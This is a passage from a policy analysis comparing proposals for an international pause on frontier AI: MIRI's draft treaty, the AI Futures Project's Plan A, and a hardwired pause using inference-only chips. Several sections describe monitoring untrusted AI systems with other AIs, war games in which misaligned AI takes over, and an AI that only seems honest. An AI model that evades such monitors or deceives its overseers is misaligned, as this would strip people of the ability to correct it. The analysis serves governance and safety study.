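The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI substantially more capable or cheaper to train. It also restricts research on better AI chips and on ways to spread a training run across many small sites to avoid inspection. The technical body would ban some of this work and allow the rest under supervision. Research for a specific purpose, such as discovering drugs or modelling the climate, could continue if it did not also advance general abilities.

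That boundary would be hard to apply. A technique developed for drug discovery might turn out to improve language models, and researchers often cannot predict how others will use their results. Safety research is even harder to classify because it can make AI more capable. Companies and universities might drop legitimate projects to avoid the risk of prosecution.

The ban would also restrict speech, because it covers teaching and publishing the forbidden research. Scher and colleagues point to American law on nuclear weapons, which treats certain information as secret even if a private citizen discovers it. But they acknowledge that the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. The government's best-known case was against a magazine that planned to publish the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, and the government dropped it before the Supreme Court could rule.

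They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and defend this one only as necessary. If chip controls would fail within a few years without a ban on research, critics who want a lasting halt have to accept the ban or find another way to slow algorithmic progress.

### Checking on researchers

Many useful experiments are too small to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study by Scher's colleague Peter Barnett, which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips. The treaty would let anyone own the equivalent of 16 H100s without registering them, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

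Enforcement would be easier than this figure suggests, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Researchers eventually need more chips to test whether an idea improves a frontier model, which makes them easier to catch. Scher also estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so authorities could keep track of many of them.

He lists 28 possible measures. Some aim to prevent violations, for example by stopping the spread of models that can do AI research or by allowing chips to run only approved models. The main methods of detection have different blind spots:

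| Method | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects, including those run by governments | Projects whose members all stay silent |
| Intelligence gathering | Suspicious recruitment, chip rentals and communications | Small projects, which leave few physical traces |
| Interviews and lie detectors | Answers that justify further investigation | Skilled liars; polygraphs are not a proven screening tool |
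| Search warrants and inspections | Notes, code and records of experiments | Places that nobody suspects |
| Sting operations | People willing to join a secret project or rent chips to one | Projects that deal only with trusted insiders |
| AI review of a company's code | New training methods | Code that the company withholds or disguises |
| Resident auditors and monitoring software | Forbidden work at the office or on work devices | Work done elsewhere on private devices |
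| Advance review of research plans and papers | Accidental violations | Work that researchers deliberately conceal |
| Company records and signed statements by employees | Inconsistencies, or violations that some staff will not cover up | Well-organised deception |
| Tests of new models | Unexplained improvements | Secret models, and the cause of any improvement |
| Review of training on monitored chips | Attempts to use a forbidden discovery in a larger run | Training in secret data centres |
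| Review of training data | Forbidden improvements to the data | Much of it for now, because the methods are not ready |
| Monitoring of prompts and answers | AI models doing forbidden research | Disguised requests, and models on hidden chips |
| Monitoring of chips' power and memory use | Activity that resembles a forbidden experiment | Experiments that look like permitted work, and hidden chips |
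| Checks on chip designers and factories | Forbidden improvements to chips | Research on algorithms |

Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence the most effective ways to find secret projects. For known companies, he favours automated review of code and inference, which could protect trade secrets by passing only suspicious cases to a human. These methods would work best together. For example, a small team might escape notice while developing a new algorithm, but inspectors could catch it trying to use the algorithm on a large registered cluster.

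Secret data centres are the hardest problem because they would let a team avoid that second check. The problem would get worse if AI could do the research by itself. A secret project today needs scarce experts, any of whom might reveal it. Once AI can replace them, the project would need only chips and a capable model.

The ban could slow progress even if some people evaded it, because most researchers and investors obey the law. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, improvements that now take a year would take at least ten. But it might not, because one talented group could matter more than thousands of others.

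Bourgon expects social disapproval to help. He told Clearer Thinking that tens of thousands of people could genetically alter human embryos, but very few do, because scientists consider it unacceptable and ostracise those who try. The comparison gives the ban some support, but a taboo is less likely to restrain a government that believes its rival is cheating.

### Inspections and the response to violations

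A country that suspected another of cheating could request a short-notice inspection. The suspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision, and it would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

However, the council must approve each inspection by consensus, so as long as the United States and China are its only members, either could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this part of the draft, gives countries no right to refuse an inspection requested by another member, though Scher notes that no country has ever requested one. The draft partly compensates by letting each government rely on its own intelligence agencies and by sharing everything the technical body learns with both governments.

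The response to a suspected violation would escalate. The accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council then found a violation, it could impose more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft allows "protective actions", which include sabotaging computer systems, seizing chips and bombing data centres. These actions must be proportionate and stop once the threat is gone, and no country may use them to take territory or change a government. The draft also allows them against countries outside the treaty, on the reasoning that a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone.

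The consensus rule is a problem here too, because the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. The other could still act alone if it had credible evidence, since the draft lets any member take protective action without the council's prior approval. The two countries are therefore most likely to use force against each other when the council is deadlocked, and a strike on a nuclear-armed rival could itself lead to catastrophe. Scher and colleagues argue that a clear threat would deter cheating and that written limits would make abuse less likely, but the limits would offer little protection if the two governments disagreed about the evidence.

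A member could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to disable or hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. This requirement goes beyond earlier arms treaties. It is meant to prevent a repeat of what happened with North Korea, which withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. However, a major power that had decided to leave might refuse to give up its chips.

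### How the halt would end

The treaty would have no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- alignment researchers have solved problems successfully for years;
- experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence;
- strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous models;
- an internationally monitored project is ready to develop AI cautiously.

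Governments might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. The treaty text includes none of these conditions and provides only for a review conference every three years and amendments by consensus. The United States or China could therefore keep the halt in place after the other believed it was safe to continue. A government that lost patience might withdraw or cheat, so vague conditions could make the treaty less stable as well as prolong it.

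The ban on stronger models would also limit the evidence for ending the halt. Researchers could study existing frontier models, which are much more capable than anything the treaty would let them train. The monitored project could then test each method on slightly stronger systems. But someone would have to approve the first step beyond the limit without direct evidence that it was safe.

### Costs and political prospects

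Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would lose some benefits of more capable AI. The United States would give up its technological lead, since American companies could no longer build on it. Inspections might expose military or commercial secrets, and the halt would hurt the AI industry and financial markets. They don't estimate the value of the lost benefits, so it is hard to compare the treaty with a shorter or narrower one.

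They also admit that governments could misuse the tracking of chips and researchers for authoritarian purposes, but think the present course is worse because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. Scher warns that without careful safeguards, some methods of checking on researchers could serve political repression. This risk is small for whistleblower programmes and much greater for constant monitoring of employees.

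Scher and colleagues say that the political will for the treaty does not exist. Bourgon said the same to Clearer Thinking in May 2026, calling the draft a "first stab" by a team of six. He would start with smaller deals, such as an agreement that neither country's companies will openly release models with dangerous capabilities. Each government could easily check whether the other's companies were complying. Scher and colleagues likewise describe a gradual path, starting with joint declarations and secure communication channels and only later reaching binding limits. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing began discussing in September 2026 would be an early step on that path.

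This path takes time, and the treaty becomes harder to enforce with every year of delay. Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but they warn that the spread of chips, better algorithms and secret government facilities could weaken it. They chose the limit of 16 unregistered H100s for the algorithms of mid-2025. If the threefold yearly improvement has continued, the same protection in December 2026 would require a limit of about four. By the spring of 2028, governments would have to register every H100.

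## A verified slowdown to 2040 agreed by the United States and China

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is a proposal to let AI development continue slowly under American and Chinese supervision. In its scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, would stop the development of more capable AI and leave the restart date open.

The project's forecasters became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence leads to human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Their new proposal, Plan A, is also a year-by-year story, but they offer it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its six authors, explained it at length in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, summarised it in *Introducing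 Plan A* (2026).

| Date | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | AI improves much as it does now and becomes the main issue in the US presidential election |
| 2029 | The United States and China begin the slowdown |
| Early 2030s | Companies train stronger models under a limit that both governments raise together |
| 2032–2033 | The economy grows by about 85% a year |
| Mid-2030s | AI matches top human experts in nearly every profession, and the two governments stop further increases in ability |
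| 2036–2037 | Only 8% of Americans still have paid jobs |
| 2040 | Governments give AI systems final authority over some critical decisions, and superintelligence follows |

### What each side would gain

In the scenario, the American president elected in 2028 wants to slow AI development but fears that China would use the time to catch up. The president therefore offers China a joint slowdown that each side can verify.

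China might accept a slowdown because it feared losing control of AI. It might also accept if it expected the American advantage in computing power to keep it behind, since an enforced tie would be better than losing. Kokotajlo doubts that Chinese leaders hold either view today, and he expects them to refuse as long as they think time is on their side.

The United States would give up its lead in algorithms, since its companies would have to publish their methods. In return, the deal would preserve part of its lead in computing power. Kokotajlo regards these terms as negotiable. Other countries with large AI programmes or important parts of the chip industry would join over the next year or two, though the plan leaves open how much say they would have.

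Chip smuggling could prevent a deal even if both governments wanted one. If China did not know where its smuggled chips were, it could not prove that they weren't being used in a secret project. Kokotajlo therefore favors either enforcing American export controls properly or repealing them.

### Finding the chips and restarting training

The slowdown would begin with a temporary stop, as *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* explains. The main steps are:

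1. Both governments declare where their AI chips are, and inspectors check the declarations against the sales records of chip companies.
2. Developers stop all new training, but data centres can keep running existing models.
3. Owners move their chips to licensed data centres, which the other country's auditors can inspect. Factories send new chips only to these sites.
4. The governments negotiate detailed rules, and training resumes with monitoring equipment in place.

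Kokotajlo estimates that large data centres hold about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress. The authors think inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips. They expect the first monitoring equipment to cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment to add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

Alexander says the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, broadly supports this, concluding that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. If nobody had started building and installing the equipment by 2029, the deal would depend on cruder inspections during its first years.

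The paper also examines what China could do with the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed. In one case, the Communist Party hides smuggled chips beneath a hydroelectric power station, and the paper calculates the project's electricity supply and rate of progress. It estimates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

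Kokotajlo argues that anyone who expects faster results from a small cluster should worry even more about the status quo, because if hidden chips could produce superintelligence in two years, today's companies could do it within months. This is a good argument for urgency, but it doesn't show that the deal would work. If a small cluster is enough, the verification system fails, because the deal would slow the large companies and leave the hidden project free to continue.

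### Restraint through publication

The most unusual part of Plan A is "total research transparency", the proposal that "we'll agree to let each other see all the AI research" (quoted in *total research transparency would be nice*). Data centres used for training would publish continuous logs of their activity, including each model's design, training method and alignment techniques, while those that serve customers would keep customers' conversations private.

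Companies would not have to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished system. People could study how a company made a model but could not download it and remove its safety training.

Publishing continuous logs would make cheating harder, because academics, foreign governments and rival companies could look for violations, and rivals would have a strong motive to report them. If an inspector visited only once a month, a company could break the rules between visits, and a small team of inspectors might mistake dangerous research for harmless safety work.

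It would also reduce the reward for racing, because a company could not keep a discovery secret long enough to build a large lead. Kokotajlo wants several companies in several countries to reach similar levels, so that no chief executive or president controls the only powerful AI. Public logs would also help people find out whether a developer had secretly trained its AI to favour a company or politician.

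Companies would probably oppose this, because their training methods are among their most valuable secrets. Kokotajlo expects that governments would have to force them. Some of his co-authors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough. He replies that auditors can be corrupt or wrong, but he would welcome independent auditors if full publication proved impossible.

### Raising the limit

Once training resumed, the two governments would set a limit on AI capabilities and raise it at the same time and rate. Each would regulate its own companies. A company that wanted to take a risky step would present a safety case (a reasoned argument that its system was safe), which outside experts could challenge using the published research.

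Kokotajlo gives the example of a Chinese company that develops a way for AI to keep learning while it works. The method makes AI much more capable but breaks existing alignment techniques. If the Chinese regulator allowed the method, the United States could object, threaten tariffs or use other diplomatic pressure. Its last resort would be to destroy China's new data centres.

Plan A would let the number of chips grow while slowing the search for new algorithms. Kokotajlo thinks running more copies of a familiar kind of AI adds less risk than inventing a new kind, which might make safety techniques useless. Extra chips could also let developers use safer designs that need more computing power. For example, today's models do much of their reasoning in text that people can read. If a future design needed a tenth of the computing power but reasoned in an unreadable form, developers with plenty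 of chips could still choose the readable design.

By the mid-2030s, AI would match top human experts, and the governments would stop raising the limit. The economy would keep growing rapidly because companies could make more AI workers and robots. At first these would do only a small share of the work, but their number would double once or twice a year, while the human population would grow by a few per cent at most. In the plan's economic model, the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70% a year.

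In the scenario, governments find this so destabilising that they restrict growth to about one doubling a year by selling a limited number of permits for chips and robots. They distribute the income to citizens. According to Alexander, the payment starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices. Two of the scenario's authors discussed a figure of $10 million by 2040 on the podcast Buying Into the Singularity. No economy has ever grown like this, and the figures depend on AI and robots replacing people in nearly every job.

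### What the extra decade is for

The plan is to use the pause at expert level to solve alignment, with AI systems doing most of the research. These systems might not be trustworthy at first, so developers would keep them in secure data centres with internet connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies would watch them and report suspicious behaviour to people. Security teams would constantly try to defeat these controls and fix any weaknesses they found.

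Developers would then look for training methods that made the AI reliably honest. Kokotajlo thinks this could take a couple of years if they had enough money and were free to start again when a design failed. Vast numbers of these honest AIs could then research systems whose good behaviour they could prove mathematically. If they failed, governments could extend the pause for as long as necessary.

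According to Kokotajlo, MIRI's researchers expect the process to fail at the first stage, because officials would approve an AI that only seemed honest and its research would then be unreliable too. Better interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, would help the authors answer this objection, but so far their answer depends on techniques that do not yet exist.

In 2040, the scenario's governments hand what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" to AI. Elected leaders and other rulers still make ordinary policy, but AI could refuse an order to launch nuclear weapons during a coup. If people had misjudged the AI, the handover would be very hard to reverse. A review, *plan a by ai 2040*, observes that the scenario seems to deliberately avoid calling the handover wise.

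### If the agreement breaks down

A slowdown that lets chips accumulate creates an overhang, meaning a stock of computing power that would let companies advance quickly if the deal ended. 80,000 Hours cites Epoch AI's estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate it would grow more than a hundredfold in four years. Kokotajlo thinks that companies a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might need only a month to reach it if the deal collapsed in 2033.

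The plan would therefore enable each country to destroy the other's new data centres, a threat called mutually assured compute destruction. The two countries could use chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a code from the rival country. They could also build data centres abroad, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Each could then seize or destroy the other's chips without bombing its territory.

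Tom Davidson, a researcher, doubts that a country would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works partly because a country under attack expects terrible losses whether or not it retaliates. A country that saw its rival restart the race could still protect its own economy by doing nothing. The more its economy depended on AI, the stronger that temptation would be.

Kokotajlo agrees that the consequences would be enormous and thinks they should be, since governments would otherwise destroy data centres over trade disputes. He thinks governments would still destroy them if they expected a rival to conquer them or cause a catastrophe. He admits that they might hold back if a new American president claimed to have a safe route to superintelligence and was probably right. The threat would be least reliable in that situation, even though a moderate chance of error could be disastrous.

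Destroying the chips also wouldn't restore the situation of 2029, because companies would still have the algorithms they had published since then and could race faster than before with the same computing power.

### Slowing or stopping

Kokotajlo takes a full shutdown seriously and says he might switch to it if it proved more feasible and stable. He and his coauthors call their version Plan S. They have also discussed dismantling the chip supply chain. Davidson has proposed limiting chips instead of algorithms.

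| Plan | Chips | AI development | What remains if the agreement fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | The number grows in monitored data centres | Slow improvement, with a long stop at expert level | Better algorithms, and many more chips unless governments destroy them |
| Davidson's variant | No new data centres | Better algorithms allowed | Better algorithms, but companies must build more chips |
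| Plan S | New data centres may serve existing models | No new models | More chips, but little progress in algorithms |
| Plan S without a chip industry | Governments dismantle the supply chain | No new models | Few chips, until someone rebuilds the industry |

The main argument for Plan A over a shutdown is that international agreements often fail. Alexander notes that the New START treaty on nuclear weapons expired in 2026, three years after its suspension, and that the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. If a shutdown ended after ten years with little progress on alignment, the world would face much the same danger as before. Under Plan A, researchers would have spent those years studying stronger systems.

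Plan A would also help the monitored companies stay ahead of secret projects. If the number of legal chips doubled every year, a hidden stock's share of the total would fall from 1.5% to about 0.05% in five years. A hidden project would matter more if governments had dismantled the chip industry. The authors say that 100,000 secret chips might give a country little strategic advantage under Plan A but a significant one if nobody else could make more. They still think that dismantling the industry could be as good as Plan A or better.

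Davidson's variant avoids most of the overhang in chips. Kokotajlo finds the variant reasonable but worries that nobody can reverse an advance in algorithms. The choice between the variant and Plan A depends on whether one expects governments to carry out the threat to destroy data centres. If they would not, Plan A would leave a larger overhang than Davidson's variant.

### What a scenario can test

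These details come from a method called scenario scrutiny, which involves writing out what each government and company would probably do next under a policy and looking for steps that would fail or have side effects. A scenario has to specify where the chips are, why each side would cooperate and how to handle possible cheating, whereas a short policy paper can recommend "international verification" without explaining where the inspectors would go.

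The method helps expose conflicts between rules that seem sensible. Buying time and spreading AI widely both seem safer than a race, but together they could leave many countries with more chips if the agreement failed, so the authors added the destruction of data centres. They also considered banning AI lie detectors, because these could help dictators, but concluded that a secret government project might then have the only working ones.

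A detailed scenario also gives critics specific claims to dispute. After criticism from the researcher Richard Ngo and others, Kokotajlo changed his mind and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies before asking China to do the same.

A coherent story can still be unlikely. If a plan depends on ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of working once the earlier ones have worked, the whole plan has only about a 35% chance of succeeding. Extra detail can make such a story more convincing while adding ways for it to fail. The story can also contain an unnoticed problem that affects every step, such as a wrong assumption about how quickly AI will improve.

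The AI Futures Project has also run about 100 war games, in which participants play governments, companies and AI systems. Most began shortly before AI research was automated, and usually ended with AI that could take over if it was misaligned. In about ten, the United States and China had already agreed in principle to something like Plan A when the game began, and these went much better on average. But assuming this agreement removed the largest political obstacle, and in many games the person playing the AI decided whether it was aligned.

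The failures in these games are more informative than the average results. In one game, governments tightly limited computing power but did not make research transparent. After several years they had made little progress on alignment, and a new American administration ended the restrictions. Developers then rushed to superintelligence and lost control. In another game, developers solved alignment, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader. Both games show conditions under which extra time would do little good, though neither shows how likely such an outcome is.

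### Who decides what is safe

Inspectors cannot tell from counting chips whether a regulator is honest or brave enough to stop a project, and someone still has to decide whether a safety case is convincing. The plan acknowledges that regulators could defer to companies and that leaders could underestimate a risk because they want to succeed. Kokotajlo calls a bad decision by regulators his "number one concern".

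*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes the related criticism that the plan has no procedures for making decisions. The plan's rules for monitoring the other side are detailed, but they don't settle what happens when the two governments disagree about a new technique. Kokotajlo would leave such disputes to bargaining, backed by the threat to destroy data centres. This avoids giving either government a veto over every experiment, but companies could keep taking dangerous steps that weren't alarming enough to provoke that threat.

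He replies that any plan to build superintelligence needs people to judge its safety, and that they would judge it better with more time, public evidence and advice from rivals who want to find mistakes. He thinks anyone who finds the remaining danger too high should prefer a shutdown. His comparison with an unregulated race is fair, but more evidence helps only if officials are willing to act on it.

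### Openness and secret projects

Publishing algorithms would also help anyone who was hiding chips. If algorithms improved threefold each year, the rate cited for MIRI's treaty, the hidden 1.5% of chips could after four years do slightly more than the world's entire stock could at the start. Plan A is meant to slow that improvement, so this is what could happen if its limits on research fail.

Some critics would restrict publication instead, as MIRI's treaty would, in case someone discovers how to build superintelligence on modest hardware. Secrecy would not fully solve this problem, because if American and Chinese officials supervised each other's laboratories, both governments would learn the new method and could use it in secret. Secrecy would also make it harder for the public to judge whether a company's safety case was sound. Kokotajlo is open to stricter limits on research if governments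 have the political will and can reduce these harms. Publication seems better for exposing misconduct in known data centres, but secrecy would be better if a single discovery could let someone build superintelligence without them.

### The political odds

Two of the most common criticisms of the plan listed in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* are that America would never do it and that China would never do it. The authors mostly accept that the odds are poor, and their estimates of the chance that governments will adopt Plan A or something like it range from 5% to 20%. Semafor reported that Kokotajlo aimed for careful analysis rather than persuasion and hoped others would turn the ideas into a more compelling plan.

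He argues that politics can change quickly in a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union became allies after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, and players in the war games often agreed to shut down AI after a serious incident, though usually too late. Timing is also a problem for Plan A, because Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, a year before the scenario's deal begins. This is one reason he now favours starting with American regulation.

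A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement also objected that a government frightened enough to make this deal might take over the AI companies. That would concentrate power in the state and eliminate Plan A's competing private developers.

### If superintelligence was never near

Plan A would do less harm than a complete halt if its forecasts proved wrong. Companies could keep using and improving AI, and a limit on extremely rapid progress would rarely matter if such progress was impossible. Kokotajlo thinks that over the next 20 years even today's models could transform the economy as much as the internet did.

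Companies might also invest less in research if they had to publish the results, and useful inventions could arrive later. Both countries would have made part of their economy vulnerable to a rival to guard against a danger that never came. Alexander accepts that if AI was only going to produce some useful innovations in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything".

Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt Plan A. He still prefers it because he thinks that, under current conditions, AI is more likely than not to turn against people. Someone who put the risk without the plan at 10% could not both accept his 15% figure and support the plan.

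## A ten-year stop on training, enforced through chip design

MIRI's treaty and Plan A both rely on inspectors to check what people do with chips that could train a frontier model. A "hardwired pause" would gradually replace those chips with ones that are practically useless for training. More than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed it in a working paper in early October 2026, according to Nautilus, which interviewed Fithian and his co-author, the philosopher Wesley Holliday. The two and the economist Barry Eichengreen also described the plan in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*.

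The United States and China would both join the ten-year stop, and people would increasingly run existing models on "inference-only" chips. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue that such a pause is feasible and leave policymakers to decide whether it is desirable.

### What training needs from a chip

During inference, chips read a model's weights and use them to calculate the next piece of text, without changing the weights. During training, the chips must also measure how wrong the model's output was, work backwards to find how each weight contributed to the error, and store slightly different weights. They repeat this an enormous number of times.

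Training therefore makes extra demands on the hardware:

- **Memory:** the chips have to keep intermediate results, and usually several extra numbers for each weight, until they have calculated the change.
- **Precision:** many of the changes are tiny, and a chip that rounds too coarsely loses them. Inference tolerates much coarser rounding.
- **Communication:** each step depends on the one before, so every chip has to share its results with the others before the next step can begin. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that a model with a trillion weights needs tens of thousands of chips that can communicate as one system.

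Inference depends more on how quickly a chip can read the model's weights and the stored record of the conversation. Nvidia's general-purpose AI chips (GPUs) handle both training and inference well, so a company can use them to serve customers one day and train a new model the next.

An inference-only chip would restrict operations that training requires. Designers could leave out the means of writing new weights, support only low-precision arithmetic, fix the order of the calculations, or give the chip slow connections. Training and inference consist largely of the same multiplications, so designers could not simply remove the ability to train. The aim is to make training so inefficient that even very many of these chips would be useless for building a better frontier model.

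### Tying a chip to one model

Holliday told Nautilus that the chips could also be limited to models that had passed safety standards. One way is to make the chip check weights for a regulator's digital signature and load only those that have it. A manufacturer can also build the model's design and weights into the circuits, so no other model can be loaded.

Chips of the second type already exist. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) cites the Taalas HC1 and reports that it has ten times the performance of a GPU. A frontier model has far more weights than fit on one such chip, so a manufacturer would have to split the model across many chips.

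Chips with a built-in model are commercially risky because they become outdated when a better model appears. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends custom chips for stable, high-volume inference and GPUs for more flexible work. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue that a pause would make model-specific chips more attractive, since the approved models would stay near the frontier for years. Buyers would still have to believe the pause would last.

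Building the weights into the chip also makes mistakes harder to fix. If researchers found a dangerous flaw in an approved model, its developer could not correct the weights on chips already in use. Operators would have to filter the model's inputs and outputs or replace the hardware. Chips that instead checked for a regulator's signature could run a corrected version, but anyone who stole the signing key could approve a forbidden model.

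A fixed list of approved models would protect their owners from new competitors. An article in Mint warns that these companies could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position.

### The transition

The pause would begin years before most AI ran on the new hardware:

1. Factories stop making training-capable chips, and governments take a census of those already in use.
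2. Owners register their chips and keep using them for inference, while inspectors check that nobody is training a frontier model.
3. Factories start producing inference-only chips.
4. As the supply grows, owners retire the older chips.
5. Internationally governed "scientific preserves" keep some training-capable chips for declared research that other countries can observe.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that inference-only chips would take one to four years and rates their feasibility as medium. Until enough of these chips were available, the hardwired pause would depend on the same kind of monitoring as the other plans. Fithian acknowledges that the monitoring tools are still under development.

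Inspectors have some options in the meantime. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that monitoring can currently distinguish training from inference by the pattern of computation, though this may get harder as the two become more alike. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside AI companies, with read-only access to code, messages and records of chip use. These inspectors could catch violations at known companies but not at a secret data centre.

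A government could also order companies to use their existing chips for inference. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discusses similar rules, which would shift computing power from frontier development to serving customers or studying safety. A legal rule could take effect long before factories produced a new chip. But a company could return to training as soon as the government repealed the rule, whereas a company whose chips could only run inference would first need new hardware.

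That delay is the plan's main advantage over Plan A, in which the number of training-capable chips keeps growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a country that starts a pause six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up at that point, but less time as computing power grows. A hardwired pause would freeze the stock of training-capable chips and then shrink it, so fewer would be available than under Plan A if the agreement collapsed. The benefit would be small in the first years, when most of the old chips would still be in place.

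It would be hard to decide how big the scientific preserves should be. Researchers might need to train advanced models to find out whether a safety method works, but a site big enough for that could also produce a forbidden model. The pause could also end before anyone knew how to make more capable AI safe, because a ten-year period isn't tied to progress on safety. According to the proposal, the pause could last a decade or more depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient, which means that its length would depend partly on how long governments could enforce it.

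### Points of control in the supply chain

David Krueger (2026) also argues, in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, that an effort to stop AI has to target chips. New chips are a convenient target because a few suppliers control essential steps. ASML's most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, fill 20 trucks and three cargo planes when shipped. Their mirrors come from one German company, Zeiss. Refined rare earths and high-purity quartz also come from a limited number of places. A handful of governments could cut off most of the new supply by controlling such machines and materials, along with the production and sale of the chips.

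These controls are weaker against China. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* reports that China still depends on foreign companies for advanced lithography, but its manufacturers can make usable AI chips with older tools, at low efficiency. The Chinese company Zhipu AI has already released a model trained on domestic chips.

China makes few AI chips compared with the United States. The Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington, cites an estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, a recent Nvidia chip, in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. Fithian thinks training GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips. If the true number was not much higher, and those chips were no more powerful than B300s, one year of Huawei's production might still be enough to train a similar model. Controls on foreign machines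 might therefore not be enough, and inspectors would need access to Chinese factories.

The plan starts from the assumption that both governments want a pause if each can confirm that the other is complying. Fithian says that supply controls could greatly slow a superpower that refused to pause, but that imposing a pause on it would be much harder. Holliday suggests that the United States could pause alone for a while and that this might interest China in joining.

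### Would anyone notice a large evasion?

The proposal accepts that nobody may ever detect a person training a small model on one computer. It targets models significantly beyond Astra, which it estimates would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Anyone secretly training such a model would also have to convince the world that the chips were being used for something else, such as serving paying customers. Fithian told Nautilus that this would be less like stealing the *Mona Lisa* than like taking the Louvre's entire Renaissance collection.

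He also expects the chips to leave long paper trails. Manufacturers record the chips they make and sell, and businesses report them to the tax authorities to claim large deductions. He adds that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

Smuggling cases support part of this argument. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on tracking chips, describes the arrest in October 2026 of the owner of a Californian server business. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million worth of servers reached China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. In this case and an earlier one, investigators reconstructed the trail from shipping and payment records, but only months or years later. Training Astra took four to six months by Fithian's own estimate, so investigators could prove that someone had diverted chips and still be too late to prevent the training run. Tax deductions are also a poor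 incentive for smugglers, who have much stronger reasons to hide their purchases.

The existing stock of chips leaves less room for error than the Louvre comparison suggests. Plan A says inspectors might miss 1.5% of chips. That share of estimated American production for 2026 alone would be about 103,000 B300-equivalents, just above Fithian's minimum chip count for Astra. Using them for a single training run would still be conspicuous, because someone would have to bring them together or connect several sites, and they would draw more than 100 megawatts. They might be enough to reproduce Astra if its training needed few more chips than that minimum, but probably not to go far beyond it. Plan A also says that countries might not sustain the pause without a sufficiently comprehensive census.

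Even a good census might not remove the temptation to cheat. The paper's reply is that governments deal with each other repeatedly, so a country that cheated could lose more from the end of cooperation than it had gained. This argument works when the gain is modest and others would discover the cheating. It is less convincing if a government expects superintelligence to give it a permanent advantage, because it may then no longer care whether its rivals cooperate.

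### Smaller training runs and better use of old models

Better training methods would reduce the number of chips an evader had to hide. At the threefold yearly improvement cited for MIRI's treaty, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 after five years and two after ten. If efficiency improved by only 50% a year, the same run would need about 13,000 after five years and 1,700 after ten.

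A pause would probably slow these improvements, but people could still work on algorithms with small models, and AI systems running on inference-only chips could help them. To last the full ten years, the plan needs either much slower progress in training methods or a census that eventually finds very small clusters.

Developers can also get more out of a model without retraining it. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a model below a training threshold can reach frontier-level performance if it reasons for longer, makes repeated attempts or works with tools and other models. For example, a model that solves a problem in 10% of its attempts has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts. Repeated attempts help only if someone can recognise the right answer, which is often easy in programming and mathematics.

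The inference-only chips would be designed to run trained models, and factories could keep making more of them. Holliday argues that they would prevent recursive self-improvement through the training of new models. AI agents could still develop better tools and ways of working together around the same model. An approved model could therefore become more dangerous during the pause, so regulators would have to test both the model and how people were using it.

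Training can also include inference. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task before each adjustment to its weights. An evader could run the first attempts on legal chips and hide only the hardware that adjusts the weights. Chips restricted to one approved model would limit this because they could not run the adjusted model for the next round of attempts.

### Turning inference chips back into training chips

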